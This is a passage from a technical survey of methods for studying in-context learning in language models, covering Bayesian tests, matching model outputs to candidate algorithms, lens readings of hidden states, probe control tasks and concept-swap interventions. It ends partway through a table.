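Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They tested the martingale property, which applies when the order of the data carries no information. A Bayesian who imagines further data by sampling from their own predictions should, on average, end up with the same prediction as before, because the imagined data contain nothing new.

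The coin example satisfies this if we record each flip only as fitting the pattern or not. After three flips, the next one fits with probability 0.72. If it does, the prediction for the flip after that rises to 0.81. If it doesn't, the pattern is ruled out and the prediction drops to 0.50. The average is 0.72 × 0.81 + 0.28 × 0.50, or 0.72 again.

Strict model selection fails the same test. After three flips it still uses only the fair-coin hypothesis, so it predicts 0.5. Half of its simulated next flips will fit the pattern, and after each of those it switches to the pattern and predicts 1. Its average prediction therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75. So if GPT-3.5 does select a single hypothesis, as the coin-flip experiments suggest, it isn't Bayesian in Falck and colleagues' sense.

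The paper illustrates the practical risk with a hypothetical drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast may depend on which missing patient it fills in first, even though the order should not matter.

Falck and colleagues ran three artificial experiments with models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found violations in some settings. The models passed when they generated short continuations but drifted when the continuations were longer. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would.

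How much this matters for retrieval depends on the length of the context and where the examples come from. A growth curve uses real examples, often only a dozen or two, while the drift appeared in long runs of the model's own output. Passing the test also would not prove much, since a model that ignored its context and always predicted 0.5 would pass.

The test's definition of Bayesian is also open to dispute. It assumes that a model ought to treat order as irrelevant, but order matters in nearly all text. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the model learns from documents in which each word depends on what came before, so even ideal predictions could depend on the order of the examples. A model might then violate the martingale property because it treats a list of patients like ordinary text. But if the Bayesian account allows any assumption about order, it is very hard to contradict by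 experiment.

Later papers mostly defend the weaker claim that real models approximate Bayesian updating to varying degrees. Even the belief-dynamics formula departs from the strict rule, because its discount gives the hundredth example less weight than the first when both are equally informative.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, work out how fast evidence can overcome a misleading instruction. They prove that, for a task the model knows from training, the gap between its prediction and the right one is eventually at most

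βe^(−αN) + ε

In this formula, α is the rate at which the examples rule out the closest competing task (not the discount above), β covers everything that doesn't grow with N, and ε is the difference between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one. An instruction that applies to the whole prompt affects only β, even if someone repeats it beside every example. If each example doubles the odds of the right task, about ten extra examples offset an instruction that makes those odds 1,000 times worse. But if every example comes with its own misleading instruction, and each instruction halves the odds, adding examples leaves the odds unchanged.

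The proof covers unfamiliar instructions only under extra assumptions about how the model generalizes to them. It also doesn't determine the size of ε, which Falck and colleagues' results call into question.

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) compared real models directly with a Bayesian ideal. The task was again to infer a linear rule from examples, sometimes with a description of the approximate rule. They measured a description's value by the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. This is the horizontal distance between the growth curves with and without the description.

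Small transformers trained for the task came close to the ideal predictor. At worst, a description helped them as much as 14.3 examples, compared with 16.1 for the ideal predictor. General language models made far less use of very precise descriptions than they should have, and most of them came close to the ideal predictor only when they could reason before answering.

SynerGPT is more like the small transformers, because it was trained on the same kind of input it gets in use. This gives some reason to expect it to behave in a roughly Bayesian way on familiar drugs. There is less reason to expect this of a general language model, because retrieval normally uses the model's immediate prediction, before any written reasoning.

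Training a model for a task can also teach it assumptions that are false when it is tested. Nguyen and colleagues trained some transformers with descriptions that were wrong 10 percent of the time, then tested them with descriptions that were always right. The transformers still discounted the descriptions and got only 60 percent of the possible benefit. A model like SynerGPT may similarly apply assumptions from its training drugs to held-out drugs for which they are false. This would affect its growth curve most when there are few examples to correct those assumptions.

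### Controls on the context

A growth curve can rise or fall for several reasons, so a researcher needs to vary the examples as well as add them. The simplest control is to shuffle their order. Suppose the odds of the right candidate start at 1 to 10, and four examples multiply them by 8, 2, 1 and 1. The top candidate changes at the second example. If the order is reversed, it changes at the fourth. The final odds are 16 to 10 in both cases. So if the model treats order as irrelevant, shuffling can change when the top candidate switches but should not change the final result.

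The order of the examples may also affect a real model's output. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Their transformer's accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. A run in one order, like the one for adavosertib, is therefore weak evidence about what any particular example contributed. Running many orders and plotting each curve separately would show how much of the shape is due to order. This is especially important with a strategy such as Unknown-First, which puts less relevant examples earlier, so the curve may steepen simply because the later examples are more relevant.

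Changing the labels tests whether the model uses the answers in its examples or only the questions. Random labels remove the information in the answers, but a model may learn from reversed labels because the reversal is consistent. In their 2026 experiments, Bigelow and colleagues consistently swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" in a set of financial sentences. Llama-3.1-8B learned the new meanings, though it needed many more examples than for the personas. This makes the reversed-label control suggested earlier for SynerGPT harder to interpret. If the ranked list changed and then recovered with more examples, the model could have learned the reversal rather than gone back to ignoring the labels.

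Lin and Lee predicted that adding examples with random labels would help at first, because the questions alone can reveal which familiar task is meant, and then do harm as the model begins to fit the labels. They observed this in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4. Earlier studies had missed the decline because they used too few examples. Someone who tests a model with only four randomly labeled examples could therefore conclude that it ignores labels when it just hasn't seen enough of them.

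Another control replaces the examples with irrelevant ones of the same length. In 2023, Bigelow and colleagues repeated the judgement task with 20 random sequences. As these grew longer, the average probability that GPT-3.5 gave to "random" levelled off at around 0.6, whereas for repeating patterns it fell almost to zero. Input length alone can't account for that difference.

They also checked whether a long run of flips made the model forget its instructions. They took ten multiple-choice exam questions and added alternating heads and tails where the answer should have been. For most questions, GPT-3.5 still gave a high probability to returning to an answer after hundreds of tokens of flips. For a few, the probability dropped sharply, though usually only to between 5 and 20 percent. Forgetting is therefore an unlikely explanation for the main results, but the test can't rule it out because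 it used different prompts.

For SynerGPT, the equivalent would be to replace the tuples about adavosertib with the same number of tuples about other drugs and leave the question unchanged. If adavosertib still rose in the ranking, the model would be responding to the length of the context or to the question itself. Some of the replacement tuples should share the question's other drug or cell line, to test whether that overlap alone produces the rise.

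Finally, the experiment should cover many targets. Bigelow and colleagues used nine repeating patterns in the judgement task, and the main GPT-3.5 model changed its answer at clearly different lengths for different patterns. This suggests that it was responding to the patterns themselves. The smallest model they tested, text-ada-001, changed at about 50 flips for all nine. Its curves were also S-shaped, so a test with only one pattern might have suggested the same kind of inference. But changing at the same length every time looks more like a response to length or repetition in general. Researchers could make the same comparison for SynerGPT by plotting a separate growth curve for each of the 50 held-out drugs and marking where that drug's top candidate changed.

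## Matching predictions to candidate rules and learning procedures

Candidates can also be ways of computing an answer, instead of answers themselves. In the Turkey example, a researcher could write down "name the capital" and "name the largest city", apply both to a hundred countries, and check which one agrees with the model more often. This tests each rule directly, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the rule from a ranked list. The same method works for learning procedures, which take the examples as input and produce a rule.

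The researcher gives the same inputs to the model and to every candidate procedure. If the predictions are numbers, the distance between the model M and a procedure A after n examples is

D_n(A) = E[ (M(Pⁿ) − A(Pⁿ))² ]

where Pⁿ is an input with n solved examples and a question, and E is the average over many such inputs. Plotting this distance against n for each procedure shows which one fits best at each context length. The right answer doesn't appear in the formula, so a procedure fits well only if it reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

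### Linear regression

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) introduced this comparison in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* Each of their tasks had a hidden list of eight weights, w. Every example paired a random vector x with the label y = w · x, and the model had to predict the label of a new vector. Their main candidates were three textbook procedures:

- Least squares finds the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, it takes the shortest vector.
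- Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², which favours small weights.
- Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and moves them a fixed step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

Suppose the only example is x = (3, 4) with the label 25. Least squares gives the weights (3, 4), and ridge regression with λ = 25 gives (1.5, 2). One step of gradient descent gives 50α · (3, 4), where α is the step size, so with α = 0.02 it matches least squares. If the example is (6, 8) with the label 50 instead, least squares still gives (3, 4), but the same step of gradient descent gives (12, 16).

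The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on contexts of 40 examples. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares, scaled for the number of dimensions, was below 0.01. The other procedures matched the model's predictions clearly less well, especially one that averaged the labels of the three nearest examples. The most informative results came from contexts with fewer than eight examples, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly. The model's predictions consistently matched those of the shortest such vector.

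A second experiment added random noise to the labels. The best possible predictor is then ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the hidden weights. At every noise level that Akyürek and colleagues tried, this formula gave the λ that best fitted the model's predictions. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because the theory fixed the value of λ in advance.

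The best-fitting procedure also depended on model size. Without noise, models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. A one-layer model was closest to a single step of gradient descent, but even that fit was poor. Some procedure on a list will always be the closest, so how well it fits matters as well as how it ranks.

### Four procedures for one task

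Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, applied the method to Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The researchers generated between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states each and trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences from them. They then compared the model with four procedures:

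| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: weights the training chains by how well they fit the context, then averages their predictions | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
| Inference: ignores the training chains and counts within the context | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |

Bigram inference predicts that state j will follow state i with probability

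(1 + cᵢⱼ) / (10 + cᵢ)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i in the context and cᵢ is the number of times anything has. If state 2 has occurred five times and state 7 followed each time, the prediction for 7 is 6/15, or 0.4. Bigram retrieval is Bayesian updating over the training chains, much like the selection of a familiar concept in the theory of Xie and colleagues.

The researchers used two tests to tell the procedures apart. The first shuffled the context, which preserves how often each state occurs but destroys the information about which state follows which, so it should harm only the bigram procedures. The second tested for retrieval by giving the model sequences from a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of newly generated chains.

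They also fitted the model's predictions as a weighted average of all four procedures, with nonnegative weights that summed to 1. The remaining squared error was around 0.001 in most conditions and about 0.005 where one procedure was replacing another. With 64 training chains, the best fit changed from unigram inference to bigram inference during training, and after about 1,000 training steps it began to shift slowly toward bigram retrieval.

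That last shift improved predictions for the training chains and made them worse for new ones. On a new chain, retrieval can get worse as the context grows, because it averages many plausible training chains when the context is short but settles on the most similar one when the context is long. Park and colleagues show that, with many states, a new chain is usually further from its nearest training chain than from the average of all the training chains. A model that places held-out drugs by matching them to the closest familiar drug could have the same problem.

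The procedure can also change with the length of the context. With 32 training chains and enough training, the model's predictions were close to bigram retrieval on short contexts and unigram inference on longer ones. Its error on new chains first rose and then fell as the context grew. Lin and Lee explained a similar early rise in error by the retrieval of a wrong task, but here the error fell because the model changed procedures, not because it made a better estimate within the same one. A single growth curve may therefore cover two procedures, and its shape alone won't show where the model switches between them.

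### Choosing inputs that tell procedures apart

Even a large number of ordinary test inputs may not distinguish two procedures. Suppose a model has trained on draws from two equally common urns, one with 80 percent red balls and the other with 20 percent. A memorising procedure considers only these two urns, while a generalising procedure treats every share of red balls as equally likely before any draws. After r red balls in n draws, the generalising procedure therefore predicts red with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2).

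| Balls drawn | Memorising: probability of red | Generalising: probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red of 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 2 red of 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 3 red of 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 80 red of 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 50 red of 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60 red of 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 100 red of 100 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

After up to three draws, all red, the two procedures' predictions differ by at most about 0.01. A long run of draws from a training urn doesn't distinguish them either, because both predictions then approach the urn's true share of red balls. They differ clearly at 60 red balls in 100, where the memorising procedure assigns nearly all the probability to the 80 percent urn, although the sample doesn't look much like it. At 50 in 100 they agree again, because the memorising procedure gives the two urns equal probability and predicts their average, 0.50.

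The candidates take little compute to run, so a researcher can compute their predictions for thousands of inputs, pick the inputs where the candidates disagree most, and test the model on those. Averages over random inputs can hide these disagreements. If two procedures differ by 0.5 on one input in fifty and agree on the rest, their mean squared difference is only 0.005.

Park and colleagues tested one such unusual input, the sequence 0, 1, 2 repeated many times, which their training chains would almost never produce. When bigram inference dominated, the model continued the pattern with 100 percent accuracy. Later in training, when bigram retrieval dominated, it followed the training chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to a third. A model that used unigram inference and always predicted the same one of the three states would also be right a third of the time, but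 its predicted sequence would be different.

### Behaviour as an average of strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which procedure a model would use. They studied urns like those above (with more colours and many more urns), linear regression and a classification task. In each, they treated the model's prediction as an average of a memorising and a generalising procedure, weighted by the posterior probability of each after training. The odds of memorising are given by

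log odds = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better the memorising procedure predicts the training data. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two procedures, estimated by compressing their code and data with standard programs. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ. The first term has the same form as the context-example term in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, but here the evidence comes from training.

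Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising procedure, which doesn't have to store every urn. As training continues, the memorising procedure's better predictions outweigh its complexity. With more training tasks there is more to store, so the switch to memorising comes later. The formula predicts that this delay grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experimental results largely matched this prediction.

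The researchers fitted the three constants to some combinations of training length and number of tasks, then compared the formula with the models on both those combinations and ones left out of the fit. The average R² was 0.97 for linear regression, and the average rank correlation was also 0.97 for the urns. For classification, the formula matched the model 92 percent of the time on average.

Some of this fit may come from inputs where the two procedures agree, since the comparison used sequences from the training tasks. On those inputs, any weighting of the two would predict the model well, as in the urn example. The formula's posterior for memorising also correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with a separate measure of whether the model was closer to the memorising or the generalising procedure, which is a more demanding test. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to extend the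 analysis to new tasks, where the choice of strategy matters most.

That separate measure has a blind spot of its own. It is

½ + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / [2 d(G, M)]

where d is the distance between two sets of predictions, h is the model, and M and G are the memorising and generalising procedures. The result is 0 when the model matches G and 1 when it matches M. But it is 0.5 whenever the model is equally far from both, whether it blends them or does something unrelated. The absolute distances, which the paper also reports, are needed to tell these cases apart.

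### Familiar functions on unfamiliar tasks

In linear regression, models can handle weights they have never encountered, but it is less clear that they can learn a new type of function. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each transformer on all three. For comparison, they took a function of the type each transformer had trained on and fitted it to the same context examples by gradient descent.

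On an unfamiliar type of function, each transformer's error approached that of this comparison model as the context grew. For instance, when a transformer trained on linear functions was given quadratic data, it behaved much like a linear model fitted to that data. This evidence is somewhat indirect because it compares errors rather than predictions, and different predictions can have the same error. If the right label is 5, predictions of 4 and 6 are both off by 1.

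The shape of the error curve gives better evidence. The functions had 20 input coordinates, and the error of the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions rose sharply at exactly 20 examples when the task was new. The error of linear regression also peaks there. With 20 examples and 20 weights, linear regression can fit every label exactly, including the part that no linear rule explains, but this often requires extreme weights. With more examples, it can no longer fit every label exactly, and the weights become more moderate. A procedure unrelated to linear regression would be unlikely to peak in the same place.

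Wang and colleagues found a similar preference for familiar procedures in Llama-3-8B. Some of their prompts paired words with answers spelled backwards. For a list of countries and capitals, the correct continuation for Turkey would be "arakna" (Ankara reversed). The model reversed the query itself, which would give "yekrut", more often than it gave the correct answer, although neither was common. The researchers suggest that reversing a given word is the more familiar task.

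The same model performed close to the 10 percent expected by chance when it had to learn a random linear mapping from word embeddings to ten labels. It did far better when it could look up the answer from an earlier occurrence of the same query. Llama-3-8B's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates and the contexts held at most about 1,000 examples, so even a good linear method could estimate the mapping only roughly. This makes the failure weaker evidence that the model cannot learn linear mappings, and the linear method's accuracy would be a fairer standard than 100 percent.

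These results suggest caution about unfamiliar items in candidate retrieval. A growth curve can improve steadily even if the true rule lies outside a family of rules familiar to the model, because the model is finding the best approximation within that family.

### A match in order but not in value

Sometimes a procedure predicts the model's decisions well but not its scores. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers to decide which of two groups a point came from, given labelled points from both. The best decision rule compares the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two groups with a threshold. Any transformation that preserves the order of these ratios gives the same decisions if the threshold is transformed in the same way.

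In one task, both groups had the same centre but different spreads, so the decision depended on how far a point lay from the centre. The transformer was right in 83.0 percent of cases, compared with 84.0 percent for a procedure that knew the true spreads. The ordinary correlation between the model's scores and the true log-likelihood ratio was only 0.60, but the rank correlation was 0.98. The model ranked the points in almost the same order as the true ratio but compressed the extreme scores. A comparison based on squared distance would have treated this compression as a mismatch with the procedure.

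In the other task, the groups had different centres and a random shift moved both. The model reached 78.3 percent, against 84.6 percent for a procedure that was given the centres and the shift. The model's correlation with the true ratio was 0.86, but fell to 0.567 when the shifts were much larger than in training. Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the model uses an approximation suited to its training data.

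The 6.3-point gap doesn't establish this, though it may well be right. The model has to estimate the centres from a limited number of points, whereas the ideal procedure is given them. A better candidate would estimate them from the same context. The paper also tested a procedure that weights the labels of nearby points by their closeness. Its scores correlated only weakly with the model's, so simple similarity matching is an unlikely explanation.

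### What equal predictions leave open

Even a perfect match doesn't show how a model computes its predictions, and neither does a ranked list. For example, programs can compute least squares in different ways. One solves for the weights with a single formula, another updates them after each example, and a third starts from zero and runs gradient descent with small steps until the error stops falling. All three end with the same weights, even when several sets fit, in which case they all reach the set with the smallest norm. No choice of inputs could therefore distinguish them by their predictions. The "gradient descent" in the comparison above differed from least squares only because it stopped after one step.

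Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measures only agreement between outputs, "regardless of the algorithm used to compute this output". They also prove that a transformer could either carry out a step of gradient descent or update a ridge regression solution to include one new example, so the architecture alone doesn't show which algorithm a trained model uses.

The size of a model can rule out some computations. One construction for ridge regression with d weights needs room for roughly d² numbers at each position, or 64 for eight weights. Trained models came close to ridge regression with hidden states of only 16 numbers, so they presumably use a more compact method. Only evidence from inside the models could identify it.

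The true procedure may also be missing from the list. Park and colleagues added four irrelevant procedures, such as always predicting state 0, and the fit gave them almost no weight. This shows that the fit can reject bad candidates, but not whether a good one is missing. Their results suggest that something was missing, because when they used weights fitted on training chains to predict the model's error on new chains, the predicted error was always slightly too high. They suspect that the model relies more on retrieval when a sequence comes from a familiar chain, which a fixed set of weights can't represent.

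A defender of the method can reply that the same test largely succeeded. The researchers fitted the weights without any new chains, yet the weights predicted when the error on such chains would rise and fall during training. Any rival explanation would have to account for the same pattern. Each new kind of input on which a match holds rules out the procedures that would behave differently there, which is progress even if several computations remain possible. The differences between those computations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's answers.

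The method could also clarify what information SynerGPT's retrieval model uses. One possible procedure would choose the training drug whose partners and cell lines overlap most with those in the context, ignoring the synergy labels. Another would compare the labels too. Both would return the same drug for many contexts. A researcher could tell them apart by finding two training drugs tested with the same partners in the same cell lines, but with opposite results. Given one drug's results as context, the first procedure would score both drugs equally, while the second would choose the drug the results came from.

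## Finding candidates in hidden states and testing whether they are used

Researchers can also look for candidates in a model's hidden states. They still compare a vector with a fixed list, but the vector now comes from the middle of the computation and may contain information that the rest of the model never uses. They therefore also change the hidden state to test whether the model uses the candidates they find.

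### From a hidden state to a list of words

A language model scores possible next tokens by multiplying its final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In 2020, a writer known as nostalgebraist proposed applying this matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. The method, called the logit lens, ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer, as if that layer were the last.

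The logit lens decodes every layer as if all layers represented words in the same way. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, Ankara with the vector (1, 0) and Istanbul with (0, 1), and a middle layer's hidden state is (1, 3). The logit lens gives Ankara a score of 1 and Istanbul a score of 3. If the later layers swap the two coordinates, the final state is (3, 1) and the model outputs Ankara. The logit lens wrongly ranked Istanbul first because the middle layer used different coordinates from the final layer.

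In 2023, Belrose and colleagues addressed this with the tuned lens, which learns a separate linear map for each layer. They trained each map to reproduce the model's final output, so the lens can miss intermediate steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out "spider" before it can answer "8", but this training does not reward the lens for returning "spider". Gurnee and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer in such cases.

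Their own method, the Jacobian lens, instead measures how small changes to a hidden state affect the final layer. For layer ℓ, they compute the matrix

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

where h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The average E covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then by the unembedding matrix. In the two-word example, J_ℓ is the matrix that swaps the coordinates, so it turns (1, 3) into (3, 1) and puts Ankara first. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves the state unchanged.

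The top word is therefore the one the hidden state most tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the question about legs, "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top first, then 42, and finally 49 in the last few layers.

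This pool contains only single tokens, so the basic lens cannot return a name like "adavosertib", which a language model would normally split into several tokens. The readings were also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. In the last several layers, the Jacobian and logit lenses largely agreed.

### Comparing a state with stored states

The candidates can also be hidden states from the same model. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LatentLens* to study models that process both images and text. These models convert each patch of an image into a vector that a language model can process alongside words. The researchers wanted to know whether the language model represents, say, a patch of a clock tower much as it represents the word "clocks".

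They first ran about 3 million image captions through the language model and stored the hidden states for the words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 for each vocabulary token. They then took the hidden state for an image patch, ranked the stored states by cosine similarity to it, and returned the captions the closest ones came from. For a patch of a tower, the search might return "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". The same vocabulary word can appear as several candidates, each with its own context.

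GPT-5 scored the readings using the patch, its surroundings and the five best-matching words. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word described something visible there, something related, or something elsewhere in the image. Across 15 models, 68 percent of patches were interpretable, compared with 24 percent for the logit lens and 32 percent for the method that compares hidden states with the model's input embeddings.

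The logit lens can also reflect what the model will output next rather than what a state represents, a difference that matters in candidate retrieval. When an image contained the written word "couch", the nearest stored state was for "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word.

The 68 percent may partly reflect the choice of pool. Image captions mostly describe everyday objects and scenes, so even a poor match is more likely to fit a photograph than a random word fragment from the vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may have influenced the results. When they tested three models with only a thousandth of the stored states, the share of interpretable patches fell from 71.6 to 58.4 percent, which suggests that a fairly rough match was often enough. Judging each patch's words against a different photograph would provide a simple baseline.

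Position can also affect the nearest neighbours. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) placed the same text after different numbers of context examples and compared its hidden states. The states were more similar when their positions were closer together, and this was also true of hidden states from different texts. A state after twelve examples might therefore match a stored state partly because both came late in an input. Storing reference states from the same position would reduce this problem.

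### How the readings change with more context

Cho and colleagues also found that examples improve a model's representation of the text it has to classify. As the number of examples increased, texts that were close together according to a separate embedding model were more likely to be close together in the language model's hidden states. So if a reading of the same text improves after eight examples, the model hasn't necessarily gained information about that text. As with the reverse dictionary, it may have learned which features of the text matter for the task.

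An experiment with the Jacobian lens is closer to candidate retrieval. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of animals, one word at a time. After "shark", the top words included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, most of the top words were animal words. We would expect this if the model had narrowed the category from "things to do with the sea" to "animals". But each new animal may just have made related animal words more likely, without the model inferring any category. One could test this by adding a word that fits the category but has few associations with the other words, or one that has many associations with them but does not fit.

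In small models, researchers can work out how such a summary forms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, returned to the Markov chains that Park and colleagues had used to compare four procedures. Their transformer also had two layers. When it used bigram retrieval, which identifies the training chain from its transitions, the first layer computed an embedding λ for each pair of neighbouring states. The second layer then averaged the embeddings:

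φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The average φₙ is a task vector, a summary of the context that identifies the task. The final part of the network combined it with the current state to predict the next state. The nth pair moves the average 1/n of the way from its old value to that pair's embedding, so later pairs tend to move it less. The task vector forms gradually, but the nearest training chain can change suddenly when the vector crosses the boundary between two chains, as the top candidate did in the earlier coin example.

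A linear decoder recovered the posterior over the training chains from the vector φₙ, but φₙ did not directly encode how often each transition had occurred. These findings are a better reason to describe the model as identifying a chain than a match between outputs would be.

When the same kind of model used bigram inference, it relied instead on an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. An induction head needs no summary of the whole task. But Gibson and colleagues also showed that, with suitable architectures, a network that averages embeddings can perform bigram inference. The two mechanisms can therefore produce the same ideal predictions, although only one of them has a task vector.

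In deeper models, what a reading recovers also depends on which layer it comes from. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studies a transformer in which each layer can use what earlier layers have inferred to select which information to extract next. This helps when the possible tasks form a tree, because one layer can identify the main branch and the next can distinguish its smaller branches. A reading from a middle layer may then identify the right branch but not the right candidate within it, even if a later layer finds that candidate. For tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the paper's theory predicts no benefit from the extra layers, because the best choice of what to extract next does not depend on what the model has found so far.

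### When the model can do without the candidate

A word can rank first in a hidden state without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish that never named the language, followed by different questions. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens readings about equally often for every question. The researchers then swapped the part of the hidden states that pointed toward "Spanish" with the part that pointed toward "French".

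| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of question on almost every trial but had little effect on the other two. The readings alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

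The experiment shows that the candidate the researchers could read at the question was unnecessary for two of the tasks. It doesn't show that the model could continue the passage without representing Spanish anywhere. The researchers changed the hidden states only at the question's positions, so the model could still take the language from the passage itself. It may also represent the language in a form that the lens does not detect. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether their readings affect the model's behaviour, so the candidates they read from image patches might also be unnecessary.

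### A probe may learn the answer itself

The problem is greater when researchers train the reader. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from another model's hidden states. If it succeeds, the states must contain enough information to predict the property, but the probe may have done most of the computation itself. For example, a list of country names doesn't include their capital cities, but a probe with enough training examples could learn to convert each name into its capital.

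*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed, so "dog" might have tag 17 in every sentence. Since these tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on the real and the random tags and called the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity.

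The hidden states came from ELMo, an older language model. The first two probes below have the default settings, and the third has a much smaller hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes have almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the large one memorises random tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones. Its 97.3 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make individual words easier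 to recognise.

Later papers questioned the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task. The best method for the control is pure memorisation, so it doesn't resemble the task it is supposed to check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48 percent on random tags even though other tests suggested that the probe contributed little. The paper questions whether a high score on random tags must come from the probe alone, since the hidden states make words recognisable and some probes may use this better than others. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how much information is needed to reproduce the labels from the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise many separate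 cases scores worse because memorisation takes more information.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would lead to the right answer if inserted into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the outcomes only among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

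The same control would also work for a growth curve. A probe that predicts whether the model will identify a drug may only be detecting how many examples the context contains. Shuffling the outcomes among contexts of equal length would show whether the probe detects anything else.

### Swapping one candidate for another

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped candidates and worked out in advance what the new answer should be. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is better evidence than removing "spider" and seeing the model fail, because almost any damage could make it fail.

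They repeated the swap for 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer became the one that matched the replacement in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The vector for "ant" may already point partly toward "6", in which case the swap could have inserted the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model still had to calculate the answer from the concept.

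They also tested whether the lens captures the part of a concept that matters. For 90 questions, they estimated each intermediate concept's full representation without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split this representation into two parts: a combination of at most 25 of the lens's word vectors, and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

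| Part swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
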